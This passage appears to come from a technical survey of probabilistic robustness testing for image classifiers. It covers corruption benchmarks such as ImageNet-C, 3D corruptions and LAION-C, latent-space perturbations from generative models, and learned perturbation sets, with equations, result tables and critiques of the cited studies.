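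They draw the program's setting at random from a continuous range, measure the visible change in each resulting image, and calculate accuracy at each level of change. Then they fit these points with a smooth curve that can only fall, and the area under it is the score. The score treats every level of visible change as equally likely, however many test images fall there.

ImageNet-C has large gaps on this scale. Shen and colleagues divided the range into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. Among the nine ImageNet-C corruption types they tested, coverage was lowest for motion blur and glass blur (33%) and highest for brightness (59%). Almost all the images with Gaussian noise lie in the upper half of the range, so the benchmark hardly tests mild noise. This gap affects how models rank. Of two ResNet-50s trained on images with altered textures, one is more accurate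 on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the other scores higher over the full range.

Shen and colleagues also tested 7,718 people, recruited online, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. On glass blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 47% accuracy, while people averaged about 82%, as inferred from the published comparison. But three networks beat people on Gaussian noise once the visible change passed 0.85, where human accuracy drops quickly.

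An evaluator who uses a uniform distribution over visible change is still choosing how to weight the corruptions. Shen and colleagues say that an evaluator could, for example, give more weight to heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic. Their range also includes images with almost nothing left to recognize, where the corruption no longer preserves the label. An evaluator could use the human data to end the range where people stop recognizing the object.

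The human results also raise a problem with counting each corruption type separately. People's accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable across Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise, and across five kinds of blur. For people, ImageNet-C's three noise types are close to one type counted three times. Counting them as one type in the invented example would put model B ahead, 68.5% to 64.6%. But networks respond differently to different kinds of heavy noise, and merging the types would hide those differences.

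### Adding depth to the scene

Changing the weights does not change the corrupted images, some of which are physically implausible. Motion blur in ImageNet-C smears the whole picture equally, but a moving camera blurs nearby objects more than distant ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or the full three-dimensional shape of the scene.

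Fog is the simplest case. If R is the color of a pixel in clear air, A the color of the fog and d the distance to that point, the foggy pixel is

R × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd)),

where β sets the thickness. If the fog leaves half of an object's light at 10 meters, it leaves only an eighth at 30 meters.

For corruptions with a counterpart in the older list, Kar and colleagues set each severity level so that both versions alter the images by the same average amount, as measured by SSIM, an index of image similarity. A difference in scores should then come mainly from the form of the corruption, not its strength.

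"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" checks the realism of its focus effects against 200 images made in Adobe After Effects, which is professional software. A network that estimates surface orientation made errors on the two sets with a correlation of 0.80, and the older defocus blur matched the After Effects images less closely. This supports the use of depth, though the After Effects images are synthetic too. Separate evidence is needed to show whether scores on any of these corruptions predict accuracy on real photographs.

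ImageNet has no depth measurements, so the ImageNet version uses another network's depth estimates. Model rankings are broadly similar to those on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. One exception involves the training methods ANT and AugMix. ANT adds noise that a second network has learned to make difficult, and AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of each image. ANT has the better mCE on ImageNet-C, but the two are about equal on the depth-based corruptions.

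### Training images that resemble the test

An advantage on one list of corruptions can disappear on another. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, attribute much of this to resemblance between the test corruptions and augmentations, the random changes that developers make to training images. The benchmark's rules discourage training on its 15 types but allow other distortions, some of which closely resemble those types. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur.

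Mintun and colleagues measured the resemblance with a network trained on ordinary images. A transformation's coordinates are the shift it causes in the activations of the network's last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average position to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the closest sample instead of the average because a few similar training images are enough to keep error on a corruption low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

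They then trained a network with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations and tested each network on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so the networks trained on closer augmentations generally made fewer errors. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

As a further test, they wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with default training would have about the same error on both sets. ResNet-50s had these average errors on the two sets:

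| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random squares of the image, cuts the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. AugMix's reduction shrinks from 8.9 points to 5.3. The ranking of ANT and AugMix reverses on the new set, and the gap between them also closed on the depth-based corruptions. For five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as architecture or more training data, the error changes by between −3.4 and +1.1 points between the two sets, which makes it unlikely that the new set is simply harder.

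Even these results depend on which corruption types are included. If two of the ten new types were removed, training with AutoAugment would give an error of 57.3% and training with Patch Gaussian 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for default training.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. It is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good ImageNet-C result as evidence that a network will handle corruptions it was not trained on. If the score is used to estimate how often a deployed system will err in fog, training the system on foggy images does no harm, provided the test fog resembles real fog.

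### Where current models stand

The CIFAR-10-C leaderboard at RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, is now mostly a historical record because its methods date from 2020 to 2022. The best two score 92.78%, compared with 73.46% for a network with ordinary training. One entry scored 85.04% after training with Gaussian noise on half of each batch, and it carries a note that the test also contains Gaussian noise.

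The leaderboard is also relevant to PRBench's suggestion about adversarial training. A network trained against L2 attacks, without extra data, scores 84.90%, and one trained against L-infinity attacks of radius 8/255 scores 76.37%. Both score higher than the ordinary network, but they are also larger. Norm-ball training appears to help more with this mixture of noise, blur and weather than it did with rotation or contrast, though several augmentation methods score higher.

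Recent work mostly tests large pretrained models, often by training only a simple classifier on top of them. *DINOv3* (2025) tests Meta's model of the same name this way. The model has seven billion parameters and was trained on unlabeled images. On the paper's ImageNet-C measure, where lower is better, DINOv3 scores 19.6, its predecessor DINOv2 24.1 and Google's SigLIP 2 30.0. ResNet-50 does much worse on either scale, with an average error of 61% and an mCE of 76.7. The gap between DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 does not appear in clean accuracy, since SigLIP 2 classifies 89.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and DINOv3 88.4%.

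Many such models have already been trained on images with these corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. The paper's replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. Across nine models pretrained on LAION data, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new benchmark, compared with about 10 on older ones. The wider spread makes models easier to tell apart, but images like these mosaics are rare in practice, so average accuracy over the distortions is a poor guide to error rates in use.

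The distortions make the images hard to classify, but most remain recognizable. Training one large network on them raised its average accuracy over the six types from 57% to 88%. The network may have used cues that people would miss, though. Li and colleagues also set the top severity so that either people or a standard network could only guess.

They also tested 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best models now match or beat the best person on most of the distortions. Shen and colleagues had judged models less favorably a year earlier. The newer study gave participants 2.5 seconds per image instead of 0.2, so time pressure on people does not explain why models did better. But it tested newer models, and it compared the best model with the best person on each distortion, whereas Shen and colleagues compared each network with average human accuracy over the full range of visible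 change. The distortions also differed, and models had their clearest lead in the newer study on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, while the earlier study found them weakest on blur.

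## How do the latent codes of a generative model define a neighborhood?

A generative model trained on many faces or bedrooms can make changes such as turning a photographed face slightly to the left or giving a bedroom different curtains, because similar latent codes usually produce similar images. Rotations and corruptions cover only the changes that someone has written a program for, and no short program can make changes like these.

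An encoder E converts the image x into a code, l = E(x). Random noise changes this code to l'. A decoder D converts l' back into an image, and the classifier h labels that image. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that h(D(l')) = y.

### Getting from an image to a code

How an evaluator finds an image's code depends on the type of model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce images. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, in which every number is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder computes a code quickly, but the compression loses detail.

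A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator, which tries during training to tell the generator's images from real ones. It has no encoder, so to find a code for an existing photograph, the evaluator has to invert the generator, usually by adjusting a code until its image resembles the photograph. The match may be poor. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for StyleGAN, a family of GANs. If all the generator's layers share one style vector of 512 numbers, the reconstructions are unfaithful. A separate vector for each layer fits the photograph better, but changes to the code then work less well. The paper's method starts from an imperfect match and adjusts the generator's weights for that one photograph.

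A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible steps, so decoding an image's code returns that image exactly, apart from rounding error. The code must be as long as the image, though, which is 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise. Luzi, Mayer and colleagues (2022), in *Boomerang*, use one to sample near a given image x₀ without inverting anything. They mix the image with Gaussian noise n,

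x_t = √α × x₀ + √(1 − α) × n,

and then run the denoising steps from that point. The later the step t at which they start, the smaller α is. With little noise, the result is close to the original. At the maximum, nothing of x₀ survives and the model generates an unrelated image. The denoising steps add randomness of their own, so even one noisy image can lead to many different results.

### Separating reconstruction errors from classifier failures

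A classifier can fail on D(l') because of the noise, or because D(E(x)) was already a bad copy of x. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, define three scores that help to tell these apart:

- Latent generation accuracy (LGA) is the share of right answers on images decoded from random codes, with no real image involved.
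- Latent reconstruction accuracy (LRA) is the share of right answers on real images after encoding and decoding, without noise.
- Local latent noise accuracy (LLNA) is the probability of a right answer when noise moves the code of one real image. It is PR(x) for a latent neighborhood.

The difference between clean accuracy and LRA shows how much the reconstruction matters. In experiments on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the classifiers sort by gender, reconstruction changes the color values by a root-mean-square of 0.175 for women and 0.205 for men, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is more than 20 steps on the 0–255 scale, so a typical reconstruction is outside an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 even before noise is added. A gradient attack can fool the ordinarily trained networks with a change of only 0.0028, less than a sixtieth as much. Yet those networks score 97.6% on the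 original photographs and 98.4% on the reconstructions.

The small rise may occur because Buzhinsky and colleagues train a separate generator for each class and use the true label to choose between them, which could make a reconstructed face more typical of its class.

Reconstruction lowers accuracy more on LSUN, where the classifiers distinguish bedrooms from churches. Networks trained on noisy images score 92.8% on the originals and 89.9% on the reconstructions. An evaluator who compared LLNA with clean accuracy would attribute this 2.9-point drop to the noise instead of to reconstruction. Some of the drop may be chance, since the LSUN validation set has only 600 images.

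For one test image, an ordinary network mislabels the reconstruction but correctly labels 82.5% of the noisy versions at a noise level of 0.5. The error on the reconstruction occurs without any noise, so it doesn't measure robustness to latent changes.

The same check isn't possible with Boomerang, because it returns the image unchanged when no noise is added. As the noise increases, any defects from the denoiser increase along with the intended changes.

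### Noise that produces valid codes

The obvious way to perturb a code is to add Gaussian noise to it, but this makes the codes too long. Buzhinsky and colleagues set four conditions on latent noise of size ε. If the original codes follow the latent distribution, the perturbed ones must follow it too. As ε approaches zero, the perturbed code must approach the original. As ε grows without limit, the perturbed code must become a fresh draw, unrelated to the original. Finally, a perturbed code must be less likely the further it is from the original, so that likelihood can measure the size of a change. For standard normal codes, they use the rule

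l' = (l + εd) / √(1 + ε²),

where d is a fresh standard normal vector.

Each component of l has variance 1 and each component of εd has variance ε². These components are independent and normal, so their sum is normal with variance 1 + ε². Dividing by √(1 + ε²) brings the variance back to 1, and the components remain independent of each other. The conditions on small and large noise hold because l' approaches l as ε shrinks and d as ε grows. The condition on likelihood holds if distance is measured from the shortened code l/√(1 + ε²), because l' is normally distributed around that point with equal spread in every direction.

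The CelebA generators use codes of 511 numbers. A standard normal code of this size has a typical length of √511, or about 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Plain addition with ε = 1 doubles the variance, which raises the typical length to √1022, or about 32. This is 13 standard deviations too long, so the decoder would receive codes unlike any it was trained on. Dividing by √2 restores the typical length to 22.6.

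In a space with so many dimensions, l and d are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so the rule rotates the code by an angle whose tangent is about ε. The angle is about 14 degrees for ε = 0.25, 27 degrees for ε = 0.5 and 45 degrees for ε = 1, while two unrelated codes are about 90 degrees apart. Boomerang uses the same formula, with α = 1/(1 + ε²), to mix noise into the image rather than the code, then uses the denoiser to make the result look natural.

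*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses plain addition and then clamps each number in the code to the range seen in training. Clamping does little to reduce the code's length. If the range is −4 to 4 and ε = 1, only two or three of the code's 511 numbers would typically fall outside the range after plain addition, and its length after clamping would still be about 32.

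If the codes of real images are standard normal, the perturbed codes are too, at any noise level, because the perturbation preserves that distribution. The average LLNA over all images is then the same for every ε and equals both LRA and LGA. A plot of average accuracy against noise would therefore be flat for good and bad classifiers, apart from the effect of any mismatch between the encoder's codes and the normal distribution.

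The scores of individual images change with the amount of noise. With very little noise, almost every image scores close to 0% or 100%. With a lot of noise, all images of a class have the same score. The share of images above a threshold such as 95% can therefore rise or fall while the average stays the same. The average also depends on ε if the classifier's answer is compared with its answer on the original image instead of the true label. If a two-class network is right on 98% of generated images in a class, its answers on two unrelated images from that class agree 96.1% of the time, whereas at zero noise the agreement is 100%.

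### Does robustness to pixel changes carry over?

Buzhinsky and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST, CelebA and LSUN. In the final version of the paper, they trained fifteen small networks for each dataset, three with each of five methods. One method deliberately undertrained the networks by stopping after a single pass through the training data. The others were ordinary training, training with common image augmentations, training with heavy Gaussian noise on the pixels, and training with both augmentations and noise.

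They then searched each image's latent neighborhood for the smallest step that would change the label, starting from the image's code divided by √(1 + ε²). These are the CelebA results for ε = 0.5. Both kinds of change are root-mean-square averages per number. The last column is the share of images for which the search found no label-changing step of 0.1 or less.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest pixel change | Smallest latent change | No latent step found |
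|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
| Augmentations | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 30.4% |
| Noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| Augmentations and noise | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 24.2% |
| Single pass | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 22.0% |

Both latent measures rank the five methods in the same order as clean accuracy. Noise training makes the networks about four times as hard to fool with pixel changes, but slightly easier to fool with latent ones. On this dataset, robustness in latent space correlates with clean accuracy and not with robustness to pixel changes.

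The other datasets support this less clearly. On LSUN, the networks trained with noise have the lowest clean accuracy but need the largest latent change, 0.103. Pooling CelebA and LSUN, Buzhinsky and colleagues find that latent robustness is associated with clean accuracy, but they call its relation to pixel robustness inconclusive. Pixel robustness has a small positive correlation with the size of the smallest latent change but a negative one with the share of images that withstand the search.

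One of the five pretrained ImageNet networks also tested was built to resist pixel attacks. The smallest pixel change that fools it is 14 times as large as for the next best network, but the smallest latent change that fools it is only 5% larger than the next best. Five networks are too few to establish a correlation, though this network's large advantage in pixel space clearly came with very little advantage in latent space.

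All these results come from a directed search, which is much stronger than random noise in latent space too. At ε = 0.5, a random step is nearly five times as long as the step the search needs on CelebA, but it typically moves the code only 0.45 along any given direction, while the search moves it about 2.1 along a harmful one. If the boundary between the two labels were flat, noise would cross it less than once in a million draws for an image whose smallest label-changing step is of average length. Random and worst-case tests therefore still differ greatly after 49,152 color values are reduced to 511 latent numbers. The images that fail under random noise are those close to the boundary.

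### Birds, concepts and changed predictions

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used latent noise to test whether interpretable classifiers are more robust. They compared a standard classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named attributes, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those attributes. Both were built on the same ResNet-50. A StyleGAN generated images for CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, and BigGAN generated them for RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes.

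Both generators had an extra component that represented concepts explicitly, so the evaluators could either add noise to the latent code or switch some concepts on or off before the generator finished the image. They measured the flip rate, the share of perturbed images on which a classifier changes its prediction. The flip rates on the birds, with 15 concepts, were as follows.

| Perturbation | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
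|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise, 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Latent noise, 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise, 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck model is less stable in every row, but the differences are small. After correction for testing many settings, only the difference for five concepts is statistically significant. Even its significance is doubtful, because the test treats five samples of 200 images as independent although they come from one pool and may overlap.

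On RIVAL-10, both classifiers have a flip rate of 0.02% at the highest latent noise level and about 6% with ten concepts switched.

The paper defines the latent noise level as a limit on the total length of the noise vector, but it is more likely the standard deviation of each number in the vector. In a separate experiment, the standard classifier had a flip rate of 24.0% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per number and 39.2% at 0.10, close to the 27.1% and 42.2% in the table. StyleGAN codes usually have 512 numbers, so a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a noise vector about 1.1 long. Reading 0.05 as a limit on the total length would make the bird classifiers seem more than 20 times as sensitive as they are.

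Zhang and colleagues also used randomized smoothing to compute certified radii, the distances in latent space within which the majority vote over noisy codes cannot change. With noise of standard deviation 0.10, the average radius on the birds is 0.103 for the standard classifier, whose votes are 81.7% accurate, and 0.092 for the bottleneck, whose votes are 77.2% accurate. Both radii are less than 0.5% of the length of a typical code.

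The radii on RIVAL-10 reflect the chosen noise and sample size and give almost no information about the classifiers. They are 0.0246, 0.1232, 0.2463 and about 0.7376 for noise of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, or about 2.46 times the noise in each case. When all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the formula cannot give more than about 2.5 times the noise, however robust the classifier is, and these radii have reached that limit.

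On the bird images, a directed attack on the latent code reverses the ranking found under random noise. At the stronger of two attack settings, the bottleneck model keeps its prediction on 23.5% of images, compared with 8% for the standard classifier. Which model is more robust can thus depend on whether the test uses random noise or worst-case search, even with the same generator.

It is also unclear how many of the flips are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used only generated images on which the two classifiers agreed, and treated the shared prediction as the correct label. They did not check which species the altered bird belonged to. If changing the wing color turns one species into another, a good classifier should change its prediction. The near-zero flip rates on RIVAL-10 fit this explanation, since slightly changing a truck does not turn it into another kind of object. BigGAN also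 normally receives the class as a separate input, which latent noise does not change.

### Distance in latent space has no fixed meaning

The meaning of a latent distance of 1 depends on how the generator arranges its codes, whereas an L-infinity radius of 8/255 means the same thing for every image and every classifier. Two generators could arrange their codes differently even if both produced perfect images.

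Two generators can produce the same images equally often, and so do equally well on any test of image quality, yet give an image different neighbors. For example, suppose the first generator's codes are pairs of standard normal numbers, or points on a plane. The second generator rotates each code around the origin by 10 radians per unit of its distance from the origin, then runs the first generator on the result. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of codes, because a normal distribution is equally dense all the way around each circle centered on the origin, so both generators produce the same images equally often. But two codes that lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 1.0 and 1.1, are 0.1 apart before the rotation and about 1.0 apart after it, so the same two images are closer together in the second generator's code space than in the first's.

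Training probably favors smoother arrangements than this, but the scale still varies between models. For three diffusion models, Luzi and colleagues chose noise levels of 25%, 30% and 40% of the full noising process so that images would change visibly but not drastically. An evaluator who used 30% for all three would be testing different amounts of visible change.

The effect of a given latent step also depends on which classes the network must distinguish. In the concept-bottleneck study, another network, DenseNet-161, was tested on the RIVAL-10 task with ten extra classes. At a noise level of 0.8, it changed its prediction on 0.3% of images when the extra classes were unlike the originals and on 8.5% when they were similar. A distance becomes easier to interpret if the generator learns from examples of one specific change, such as a change of lighting.

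### Two generators, two neighborhoods

A generator can produce only the variation it has learned, and it introduces errors of its own. In the ImageNet experiment by Buzhinsky and colleagues, a ResNeXt-50 correctly classifies 72.2% of real photographs and a ResNet-18 64.2%. On BigGAN's images, the ResNet-18 is more accurate, at 77.9% to 76.1%. Both networks are more accurate on the generated images, partly because the evaluators shortened the latent codes to improve image quality, which favors typical examples. Since using generated images reversed an eight-point lead even with unperturbed codes, small differences in latent robustness between networks may also be specific to that generator.

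Maryam and colleagues compared generators more directly by running the same search with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on five classification tasks. The search favors codes that make the classifier less confident in the right answer, and stops at the first misclassification. 364 people judged the resulting images. VAEs were good enough for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models did better, producing up to 80% more misclassified images that people still recognized as the original class.

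These are counts of failures found by a search, so they don't estimate how often random latent changes cause errors. The VAE starts from the code of a real test image, while the GAN and the diffusion model start from random codes. Starting from random codes avoids inversion, but the neighborhood then surrounds a generated image. The comparison shows that the generator affects which failures a test finds, but it doesn't show how much the probabilistic robustness of one photograph would change with a different generator. To measure that, an evaluator would have to encode the same photographs with at least two generators, match the amount of visible change, and report each score next to the accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions.

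### When the true class changes

A large enough step in latent space can turn the object into something else. Generators that take the class as an input, or that are trained on only one class, make this less likely but cannot rule it out. Maryam and colleagues show a generated digit that looks like real handwriting but no longer belongs to its intended class, and another that isn't a recognizable digit and so has no correct label.

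Christensen and colleagues asked 25 people to label altered versions of 40 ImageNet photographs. The participants chose the original class for 95% of the untouched photographs and 90% of those altered by the paper's method, which limits the visible change. They chose it much less often for images altered by an earlier method that changes only StyleGAN's latent code. Both methods search for images that fool a classifier, so the rates may differ for random steps.

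Automated checks can detect images that look like nothing in the training data, and *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compares such checks with human judgment. But these checks will not detect that a 4 has become a 9, because both are ordinary digits.

Suppose a classifier keeps the original label on 900 of 1,000 latent draws, and human reviewers find that 40 of the 100 apparent failures no longer show the original class. Excluding those 40 draws raises the score from 90% to 93.8%. Reviewers also need to check a sample of the 900 successes, because the score counts a draw as correct even when the object's class has changed and the classifier has wrongly kept the old label.

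## How can a neighborhood be learned from examples of real change?

Two photographs of the same room under different lamps record a real change that would be hard to write as a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generative model on such pairs and use it to make similar changes to new images. The images the model can produce from one original, within a chosen limit, form a learned perturbation set. Unlike a general-purpose generator, which varies whatever its codes control, this model learns only how the two images in a pair differ.

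### From pairs of images to a neighborhood

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a VAE whose networks also receive the original image. Write x for the original and x̃ for its changed version. The CVAE has three parts:

- The encoder takes both images and outputs a normal distribution over codes that describe the change from x to x̃.
- The prior network takes only x and outputs a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), over codes for changes that x might undergo.
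- The decoder g takes x and a code z and outputs a changed image.

Training reduces the decoder's error in reproducing x̃. It also keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior network's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Otherwise the codes of real changes could lie anywhere, and an evaluator with only x would not know where to find them.

After training, the evaluator no longer needs the encoder. The neighborhood is

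S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)u, ‖u‖ ≤ ε },

where u has one component for each number in the code. To turn this set into a perturbation distribution, Wong and Kolter draw u from a standard normal distribution cut off at length ε. PR(x) is then the probability that the classifier labels g(z, x) correctly.

For each held-out pair, they express the encoder's mean code as a value of u, and they set ε to the greatest length among these values. A single unusual pair can therefore enlarge the neighborhood of every image. They accept this because, for resisting attacks, they prefer a neighborhood that is too large to one that is too small.

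The choice matters much less for a probabilistic score. On CIFAR-10, ε is 28 and the codes have about 500 numbers, so nearly all random draws of u have a length close to 22.4, and the cutoff removes almost none of them.

### Two tests of a learned neighborhood

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have for a real pair (x, x̃). The first, called "necessary subset", is that the set contains something close to the real change. In symbols, some x' in S(x) has

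d(x', x̃) < δ,

where d is a distance such as the mean squared error. The second, "sufficient likelihood", is that the distribution gives the real change enough probability:

E[ p( x̃ | g(z, x) ) ] ≥ δ.

Here the average is over random codes z, and p is the density of a normal distribution centered on the decoded image. The average is high if images decoded from random codes are often close to x̃. δ is a maximum error in the first condition and a minimum likelihood in the second.

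They measure the first property by searching for the code that best reproduces x̃, and the second by averaging the error over five random draws. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, the mean squared error is 0.005 for the best code and 0.029 for random draws. If color values run from 0 to 1, these correspond to typical errors of 18 and 43 steps on the 0–255 scale. So even the closest image in the neighborhood differs from the real corruption by more than 8 steps, the usual norm-ball radius.

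The average error is an imperfect substitute for likelihood because it favors models with too little variety. Suppose a lamp is on the left in half of the changed photographs and on the right in the rest, and the two versions differ by a mean squared error of D. A perfect model draws each version half the time, so its average error is D/2. A model that always outputs an equal blend of the two has an average error of D/4, although its image matches neither. Searching for the best code distinguishes the two models, because the blending model's best error is still D/4, while the perfect model's is zero.

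Neither test reliably detects false changes. The set of all possible images would pass the first test with an error of zero. Wong and Kolter also search for the image in S(x) that is furthest from x̃, and on CIFAR-10 that image's error is 0.17. But a real 45-degree rotation is far from a real 5-degree one, so a large distance doesn't prove a fault, and someone still has to look at the images.

### What the theorems guarantee

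Two theorems link these properties to CVAE training. Both assume that training has gone well enough that the average squared error when decoding from the encoder's codes is at most e, and the KL divergence for the i-th number in the code is at most Kᵢ/2. Let r be the radius within which a standard normal vector falls with probability 1 − α.

The first theorem states that some code with

‖u‖ ≤ Br + √(K₁ + K₂ + …)

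reproduces x̃ with a squared error of at most e/(1 − α). The constant B approaches 1 as the Kᵢ approach zero. The proof starts with the codes within r of the encoder's mean, which together have probability 1 − α. If all of them had errors above e/(1 − α), they alone would push the average above e, so at least one must have a smaller error. The limit on the divergence then limits how far that code can be from the prior network's mean.

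The second theorem bounds the average squared error of random draws from the prior truncated at r by He/(1 − α). The factor H grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ.

Neither bound is practically useful for the CIFAR-10 model. Its measured divergence is 69.3, so with α = ½ the first theorem requires a ball of radius at least 34, larger than the 28 that Wong and Kolter use. With the same α, H exceeds e²⁰⁰. The theorems give reason to expect that better training improves both properties, but the evidence that the method works comes from errors measured on test images, which cover only the kinds of change that someone collected.

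### Twelve corruptions in one neighborhood

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Wong and Kolter trained one CVAE on 12 types of blur, weather and digital corruption from CIFAR-10-C, at the highest severity. They kept three other types, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, for testing.

The method can learn from only a few versions of each image. On rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits, a model trained on one changed version per digit had a best-code error of 0.10, compared with 0.11 for a model trained on unlimited versions. Its average error was somewhat higher, at 0.61 against 0.54, but training on five versions per digit removed that difference. The method also works better when one image in each pair is the clean original. On CIFAR-10, the average error rose from 0.029 to 0.038 when both images were corrupted.

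Wong and Kolter then compared classifiers on the actual corruptions and under a gradient attack that searches the learned set for a value of u that causes an error.

| Training | Clean | 12 known types | 3 new types | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corruptions themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
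| On random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Against attacks in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| Against L2 pixel attacks | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Against L-infinity pixel attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

At radius 3.9, adversarial training in the learned set gives 66.1%, and training on the corruptions themselves gives 37.2%. The paper's text has 17.8% instead of 37.2%, but 17.8% is the result at radius 10.2.

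Most of the improvement does not require attacks during training. Training on random draws from the learned set gives 63.3% at radius 3.9 and, on the actual corruptions, does about as well as adversarial training. Adversarial training has a large advantage only at radius 10.2.

The attack results favor networks trained on images from the learned set, since the same decoder produces both the training and the test images. The results on actual corruptions avoid this problem, and they show training on the learned set ahead of direct training by about 3 points on the known types and 5 on the new ones. It is also ahead by 4 points on clean images, so much of the gain may reflect a better classifier overall.

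In the worst case, under attack at radius 3.9, the two networks trained on pixel attacks do better than the network trained on corruptions. On average over the 12 known types, they are 13 to 17 points behind it, though still ahead of ordinary training. The average result is more relevant to PRBench's suggestion that norm-ball training may be enough, and it is less favorable to that suggestion.

The radius also determines which corruptions the attack can use. A ball of radius 5 contains defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but not fog, frost, snow, glass blur or elastic distortion. Robust accuracy at radius 3.9 therefore provides very little evidence about robustness to weather corruptions.

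A radius also does not translate into a probability. The radii 3.9 and 10.2 are the 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of the encoder's mean codes, but a random draw from the prior has a length of about 22.4 and almost never falls inside either radius. This is probably because many components of u have no effect on the image. These components are near zero in the encoder's mean codes, but in a random draw they contain noise, which adds to the length.

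### Real changes of lighting

The CIFAR-10 corruptions are generated by short programs, so sampling them doesn't require a CVAE. Success on them also may not carry over to real changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods effective against synthetic perturbations brought little or no consistent improvement on real data.

Wong and Kolter's second experiment uses photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. A training pair is any two photographs of the same scene, since no lighting condition counts as the original. The task is to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic, and accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly.

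| Training | Changed lighting | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting condition | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs under all conditions | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random draws from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Attacks in the learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Training on real photographs gives the best result on ordinary changed images, 45.2% against 41.7% for adversarial training in the learned set. In the worst case at the full radius of 17, adversarial training does better, with 35.4% against 27.1%. At the median radius of 7.35, the two are nearly level.

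Training on real photographs also beat training on random draws from the learned set in every column. The generator's advantage is that a program can search it for difficult lighting between and beyond the 25 recorded conditions. Some of the images the search finds may be unfair, because dark shadows that hide objects begin to appear at radius 17. The test set has only 30 scenes, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

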